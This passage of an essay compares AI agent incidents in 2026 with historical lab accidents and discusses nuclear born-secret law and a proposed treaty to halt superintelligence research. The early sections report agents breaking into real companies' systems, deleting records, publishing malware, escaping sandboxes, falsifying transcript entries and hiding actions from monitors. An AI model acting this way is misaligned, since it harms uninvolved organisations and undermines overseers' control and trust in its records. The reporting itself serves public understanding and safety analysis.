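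Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the main break-in began. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its agents' role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they had already been cancelled.

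### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected to the internet.

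In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. The model continued after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them owned by a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

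The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* adds that Opus 4.7 deleted records. It also describes a fourth case, disclosed by September, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a person's private information.

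Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. By the end of August, it blamed both. In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it cited the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

### The pauses, and where things stand

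In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, most of that training had resumed by 1 September, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

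OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing, which is a weaker assurance than saying there was no way at all.

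The incidents have continued. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on press reports, describes a safety experiment by a company called Trajectory Labs that went wrong in October. The company told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. When the experimenters switched to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one again.

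### How an escaped agent differs from an escaped virus

A virus that escapes a laboratory copies itself in each person it infects. The July attack instead grew by recruiting, through the message board, agents that OpenAI had already started and that depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that a model had copied its own weights to an outside machine. A model that did so and found enough chips to run on would be much more like a virus. Not every pathogen spreads easily between people. Anthrax rarely does, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended once the people who had inhaled the spores had recovered or died.

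AI is harder to contain in one respect, because an agent can look for a way out. Spores cannot, and those at Sverdlovsk escaped because a filter was missing. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents still found flaws nobody knew about. Anthropic's accident was more like Sverdlovsk, because someone had left a path open.

AI developers have much better records than biologists do. The July investigators could study about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, whereas the virus that infected Janet Parker left no such record of how it reached her. OpenAI also found that its existing system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the system had not been running on these tests. The records may become less trustworthy, though. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had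 falsified. Wijk and colleagues saw only small attempts at this, but could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases.

OpenAI could stop its agents by shutting down the test, and a company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers. It can't make data secret again once someone else has copied it. Still, an incident like this is much easier to put right than a dose of radiation or a new strain of influenza. Descendants of the 1977 virus were still infecting people more than 30 years later.

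The people harmed had often not chosen the risk. Daghlian and Slotin were doing their own experiments, but Parker was a photographer, and the dead in Sverdlovsk lived or worked near a laboratory whose purpose was secret. In the AI cases, the researchers were in no physical danger, and most of the damage was to companies that had never agreed to take part in a test.

### Does the test create the danger?

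Critics of gain-of-function research object that scientists create a danger to study it. Lewis and colleagues report this as the main objection to the H5N1 work. Supporters argued that the work would help monitor wild viruses. AI companies make a similar case for testing. Anthropic argues that it has to know what a model can do before it can design suitable safeguards, and that it can learn this only by testing the model with the usual safeguards off.

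The case for testing AI seems stronger in one way. Without Fouchier's experiment, his laboratory would have had no new strain to lose, whereas OpenAI would still have had the same model if it had skipped ExploitGym, and would have known less about it. The first message board also appeared in training, so cancelling the test would not have removed the problem.

But OpenAI chose the test conditions, and those conditions made the model much more dangerous. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave many of them impossible tasks, and gave some enough computing power to keep going for days. When it later added the instructions and controlling software that ChatGPT normally uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The Trajectory Labs experiment is closer still to gain-of-function research, because its purpose was to see how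 badly agents would behave under pressure. That experiment could have started on an isolated copy of the website.

The tests also missed some of what they were meant to find. Anthropic wrote in its later assessment that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. This weakens the argument that the tests' benefits justify their risk, though fewer tests would presumably have found less.

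Defenders of the tests can point out that nobody is known to have been injured, and that the UK AI Security Institute found no real-world harm after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests. Researchers had deliberately connected the model to the internet for that test. This limited harm is a fair reason not to equate these incidents with Sverdlovsk, but later incidents could be worse, because the harm depended on what the models could do and what they happened to reach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Amodei was arguing for slower development, and no accident so far has come close to what he forecast.

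There may also be more harm than is known. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, citing Axios, that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to Denar.mk's Macedonian report *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, one agent reportedly accessed non-public data from Australia's Medicare programme in June, and the prime minister announced a forensic investigation. Many of the other episodes may be trivial, but people outside the companies can't tell whether they are.

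### What the inspectors could not see

Secrecy can make an accident worse, even when there is good reason for it. Lewis and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder an emergency response and make well-meaning people more likely to cause harm by accident. The Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak delayed a proper investigation for 13 years, and Bedson's false figures gave the WHO less reason to worry about his smallpox laboratory.

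OpenAI was far more open than this. It gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice, and the investigators praised the exercise as a precedent for others. But the investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the period it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones that METR had proposed earlier. The investigation left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used that model, which would interest people trying to prevent another accident as well as rivals.

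The investigators had only six days on site, so they relied on AI to read most of the material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

Companies can have good reasons to keep details from the public. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. An inspector can read such material without publishing it. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of these incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

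Inspectors can find new weaknesses in a lab's safeguards. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found several inside OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes as of late October.

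## Bans on knowledge: born-secret law and proposals to halt AI research

Safety inspectors accept that risky research will continue and try to stop it from hurting people. American law on nuclear secrets is stricter, because it can criminalize sharing an idea that someone worked out at home from library books. Some AI researchers now want governments to go further and prevent certain discoveries.

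### How an idea can be born secret

Most official secrets begin when a government employee classifies something. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, however, information about making or using nuclear weapons, or about producing fissile material, automatically became "restricted data" and stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule applies whether a government laboratory or a private citizen produced it.

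Congress had started with a less restrictive bill. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and General Groves told senators that Alan Nunn May had passed information to Soviet agents. Legislators then toughened the bill, and a section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". A new act in 1954 let private companies use some of the data to develop nuclear power. Under that act, people can go to prison for passing on restricted data if they intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe the data will harm it. The government can also ask a court to stop them beforehand.

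In 1950 the commission objected to an article about the hydrogen bomb that Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine changed the article and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### The Progressive case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly that sold about 40,000 copies, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland interviewed scientists and government employees, read public sources, and pieced together an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data, but the magazine refused.

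The government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the H-bomb. Warren (1979), the judge, writes in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that he temporarily barred publication on 9 March 1979. According to a newspaper report from the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, he then made a last-minute plea for the magazine to censor itself. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued.

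The government did not need to show that Morland had stolen anything. It conceded that the science was publicly available but argued that he had revealed "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson, *AI “Born Secret”?*). Judge Warren reasoned that freedom of speech would be worthless to people who had died in a nuclear war. Morland and his editors refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could write, so they could not hear all the evidence against them. Their lawyers attended closed hearings but could not tell them what had happened there.

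In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much the same information. Its author, Charles Hansen, was a computer programmer who had been following the case. The government gave up, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the matter on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published the article in November. The injunction had delayed the article by about six months and made it famous, much as the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* later made that book famous.

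The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Congress can forbid people to publish conclusions they have drawn from open sources. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion remains a precedent for later decisions about classification. But the opinion does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on born-secret law.

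### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a version of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, under which government agencies would classify dangerous research even if a private company or university had done it. This could keep new methods from criminals and rival countries. They argue that if AI chips are comparable to fissile material, better algorithms are comparable to nuclear science. They also point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no one else has been widely reported to have one. But the scarcity of fissile material probably explains more of that record than secrecy does, and that scarcity would not help to contain an algorithm.

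The Constitution is a serious obstacle to such bans, because American courts presume that the government may not ban a publication in advance. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the demanding test that Mark and Scher draw from that case, a publication must threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage before the government can block it. In 1979 the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had done in tests. It would have much more trouble showing that a paper on training methods would cause immediate damage, since someone would first have to use the method to train a model, and that model would then have to cause serious harm.

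The law probably protects algorithms more than weights. In the 1990s a federal court agreed with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that his encryption program was speech, because he used it to communicate ideas to other researchers. People also read and discuss the code that trains an AI model, but they don't use the model's billions of weights to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect the algorithms but not the weights, though neither question is settled.

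They think the government could more easily require a licence to release a model. Courts have accepted licensing of speech if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and allow an appeal to a judge. Companies can also secure weights more easily than ideas, so there are both legal and practical reasons to focus on protecting the finished model.

Either scheme would need a new act of Congress, and ordinary federal procedure might be too slow. An agency generally needs approval before it can ask ten or more people or companies the same questions. The approval steps that Mark and Scher list add up to 268 days, although they give the total as 208. Open-weight models have recently taken about four months to catch up with the best models, so by the time an agency had permission to ask about a new method, the method might already be in a model that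 anyone could download.

Enforcement would also be difficult. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American airman with a security clearance, leaked top-secret documents about the war in Ukraine through an online chat group, although he had promised to protect them. A law on AI research would also have to restrain people who had never worked for the government and could do some of the research on their own computers. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence may reveal more secrets.

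Nuclear law may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a company could break it if its chatbot explained how to build a nuclear weapon, even if the chatbot assembled the explanation from public sources. A company that hosts its model can filter the answers, but once it releases the weights, it can't filter what other people's copies produce. The weights themselves might then be born secret, and the developer could have created restricted data without knowing it.

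Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers in advance what it would not allow. But they also doubt that controlling information is the right approach if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct a bomb design. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had already designed one on paper from public sources. Governments might do better to focus on later steps, such as obtaining plutonium.

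### Keeping knowledge from rivals, or from everyone

Born-secret law was meant to keep bomb designs from other countries while the American government's laboratories continued to improve them. Szilard's campaign had a similar aim, and an AI company that hides its training methods also intends to use them itself.

Some people fear advanced AI no matter who builds it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the AI safety organisation MIRI, argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like today's methods. They don't believe anyone knows how to give such a system goals compatible with our survival. If they are right, a country that kept its research perfectly secret and built superintelligence first would see its own people die along with its enemies,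 and the only safe course would be for nobody to make the discoveries needed to build it.

A country can keep secrets without its rivals' agreement, but a halt to AI research would require them to stop too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

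A halt to AI research would also change what counts as cheating. A Los Alamos physicist who improved the bomb and told only his authorised colleagues was doing his job. Under a halt, an AI researcher who made a comparable advance would be breaking the rules even if she told nobody. A colleague who reported her to foreign inspectors would be helping to enforce the agreement, although nuclear law might have treated a similar disclosure as espionage.

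Nuclear powers have usually thought they were safer when they were ahead. But if superintelligence would kill everyone, the leader is the one closest to causing the disaster. On a more moderate view, a leader could use its advantage to slow down and work on safety before building the most dangerous systems. Ord rejects plans that depend on this. In Hatz's summary, he argues that even with security as good as that at Los Alamos, leaks would keep rivals close behind and leave very little time for safety work. A company with a four-month lead could not spend years on it.

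Under an agreement to halt AI research, governments would still want to keep dangerous methods secret from countries and criminals outside it. But members would need to show one another much more of their own laboratories' work, or none could be confident that the others had stopped.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty for such a halt. The United States and China would lead it and recruit other countries. Members could keep using existing AI models and buy chips under supervision, while countries that refused to join would normally be denied chips.

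The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the upper limit. Further training of existing models would face a stricter limit of 10^23. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and chose cautious ones because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

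Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and informants, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the work operators reported. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

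Suppose someone hides 16 H100s in a warehouse. Each can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so the time needed to reach the upper limit is

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 63 million seconds

or about two years. Training rarely uses chips at full speed, so four years is more realistic. That looks slow enough to be safe. But better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After three years of this, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days at full speed, or 54 at half speed.

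This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make the treaty's limits obsolete with little warning.

The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, if the work did not advance general abilities. This boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that helps a medical model learn from fewer patients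 might also help a chatbot learn from less text.

Under the draft, a scientist who accidentally discovered a banned method could report it through a secure channel. Governments could also pay unemployed AI researchers to do something else, much as an international centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

Countries would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions first, but could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The inspection rules seem weaker, because members could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours only if everyone on the governing council agreed. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so as drafted, either could apparently block an inspection of its own site. Each country would still have its intelligence agencies, which Scher and colleagues rely on heavily.

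The halt could last for decades. Governments might not end it until researchers had reliably solved problems with AI systems' goals for several years and protection against misuse had improved.

### How governments might catch secret research

In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check whether others were obeying a research ban:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
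|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, automatic review of code, research plans filed in advance |
| Chips that inspectors know about | 5 | Checks for new training methods or for banned requests to a running model |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Better security for models that can do AI research |

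Five of the 28 are ways to discourage or prevent violations rather than detect them. For example, a president could publicly order officials to refuse to join a secret project.

An enrichment plant is hard to hide, but an AI research project may need only a few chips and some electricity. Scher worries most about secret data centres, particularly if AI systems become able to do the research. At present, a secret project also needs skilled people, who might resign, talk to a friend or accept a reward from an inspector. If AI could replace them, a government could run thousands of copies of a model in a hidden building with very few witnesses. However, inspectors could record everything a declared AI system did without the objections that recording people would raise.

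A team that invented a method on a few hidden chips would still want thousands of chips to test it at scale, which makes cheating easier to detect. If inspectors reviewed all training on large known clusters, they could look for undeclared methods. They could also test models for abilities that their approved training did not explain. Finding such abilities would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating, because researchers can't reliably predict what abilities a given amount of training will produce.

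Informants would probably be the best source of evidence about hidden projects. The American securities regulator gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspections may be harder to use. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, but none has ever done so.

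A ban could greatly slow AI research even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the three years of improvement needed for the 16 hidden chips to do their work in 27 days would take 30 to 300 years. This calculation is optimistic, because the best researchers might continue in a secret government programme and AI systems might do much of their work.

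### Asilomar and mirror life

Scientists have occasionally agreed not to do research they considered dangerous. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, partly because they worried about creating bacteria that could spread new diseases. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. They still ruled out some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared.

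Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept research bans when they are unsure they can contain a new danger. Asilomar supports that claim, but it is a poor precedent for a halt lasting decades, because the biologists paused for only about seven months and could then return to nearly everything they had wanted to do. As a precaution, they could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. People who want to halt AI don't think an equivalent precaution exists for superintelligence.

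The warning about mirror life is a closer precedent. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating bacteria made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create them unless new evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

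Some of these scientists were giving up a goal they had worked towards themselves, but they thought a living mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and no company's revenue depended on making one. AI research would be far harder to abandon. Its developers are much closer to their goal and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres to reach it. AI experts also disagree more about the danger. Most specialists in mirror life consider making a mirror bacterium reckless, while many AI experts expect their work to cure diseases and make them rich.

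### Objections to a halt

If AI's critics are wrong, a halt could needlessly delay medical discoveries and cheaper services for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice beneficial abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify this. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of a comparably bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI surpassed people at every task. That result is frightening, but most respondents gave a lower number or no answer. Even people who accept 10 per cent can doubt that a treaty would remove much of the risk.

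Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, as some people would prefer, because researchers cannot predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They add that by the time a model can automate AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used models as well as how they trained them. They also don't trust early AI systems to solve the safety problems during a short pause, as some have suggested, because those systems might not be safe themselves. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

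The treaty could fail even if inspectors did their job. It would leave AI chips in existence, so a country could withdraw and quickly start training a dangerous model. Destroying the chips would give other countries more time to respond, but would also take away AI services people already use. The treaty would also depend on rivals trusting each other to comply, so it could collapse if a false rumour led one country's leaders to suspect that another was close to superintelligence and decide to build it first.

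A government that can search laboratories and monitor researchers' employment and computers could also use those powers against its critics. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of his mechanisms in this way. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if superintelligence can be controlled, between one and ten people might control it. That is a good argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone else has less reason to accept the surveillance, since the dictatorship it is meant to prevent is hypothetical.

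Secrecy can also make governments worse at deciding what to do. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the attempts to put atomic energy under international control after 1945, found that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's internal deliberation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons support for the Baruch Plan collapsed, along with Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty and domestic politics. The United States presented the plan in June 1946, asking other countries to trust an international authority with dangerous nuclear work. Less than two months later it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off even Britain, its wartime partner, from nuclear information.

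This finding is a stronger argument against classifying AI research than against an openly inspected halt. If only a few officials with clearances could read the evidence that a method was dangerous, outside experts could not correct the officials' mistakes, and China would have little reason to believe that the United States had stopped using the method. But an inspected halt would still involve some secrecy, because inspectors would have to describe banned methods precisely enough to recognise them, and cheats could use a detailed public list as a starting point.

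### Where companies and governments stand

Several AI company leaders have described their own work as extremely dangerous. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Elon Musk has suggested that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted scientists to reject much the same reasoning. In September 2026 Amodei argued for slower development, which is a much smaller request than a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training after accidents, and both have resumed most of it.

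In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Governments have not adopted this position. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July, the Trump administration called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. American chip controls, which the government tightened again in November 2026, are meant to slow China while American companies continue.

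Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet. They suggest starting with smaller steps that would be useful even without a halt, such as sharing information to build confidence between governments and developing better ways to check what AI chips are doing. If leaders later became frightened enough to halt, they would have some tested ways to check whether their rivals had halted too.
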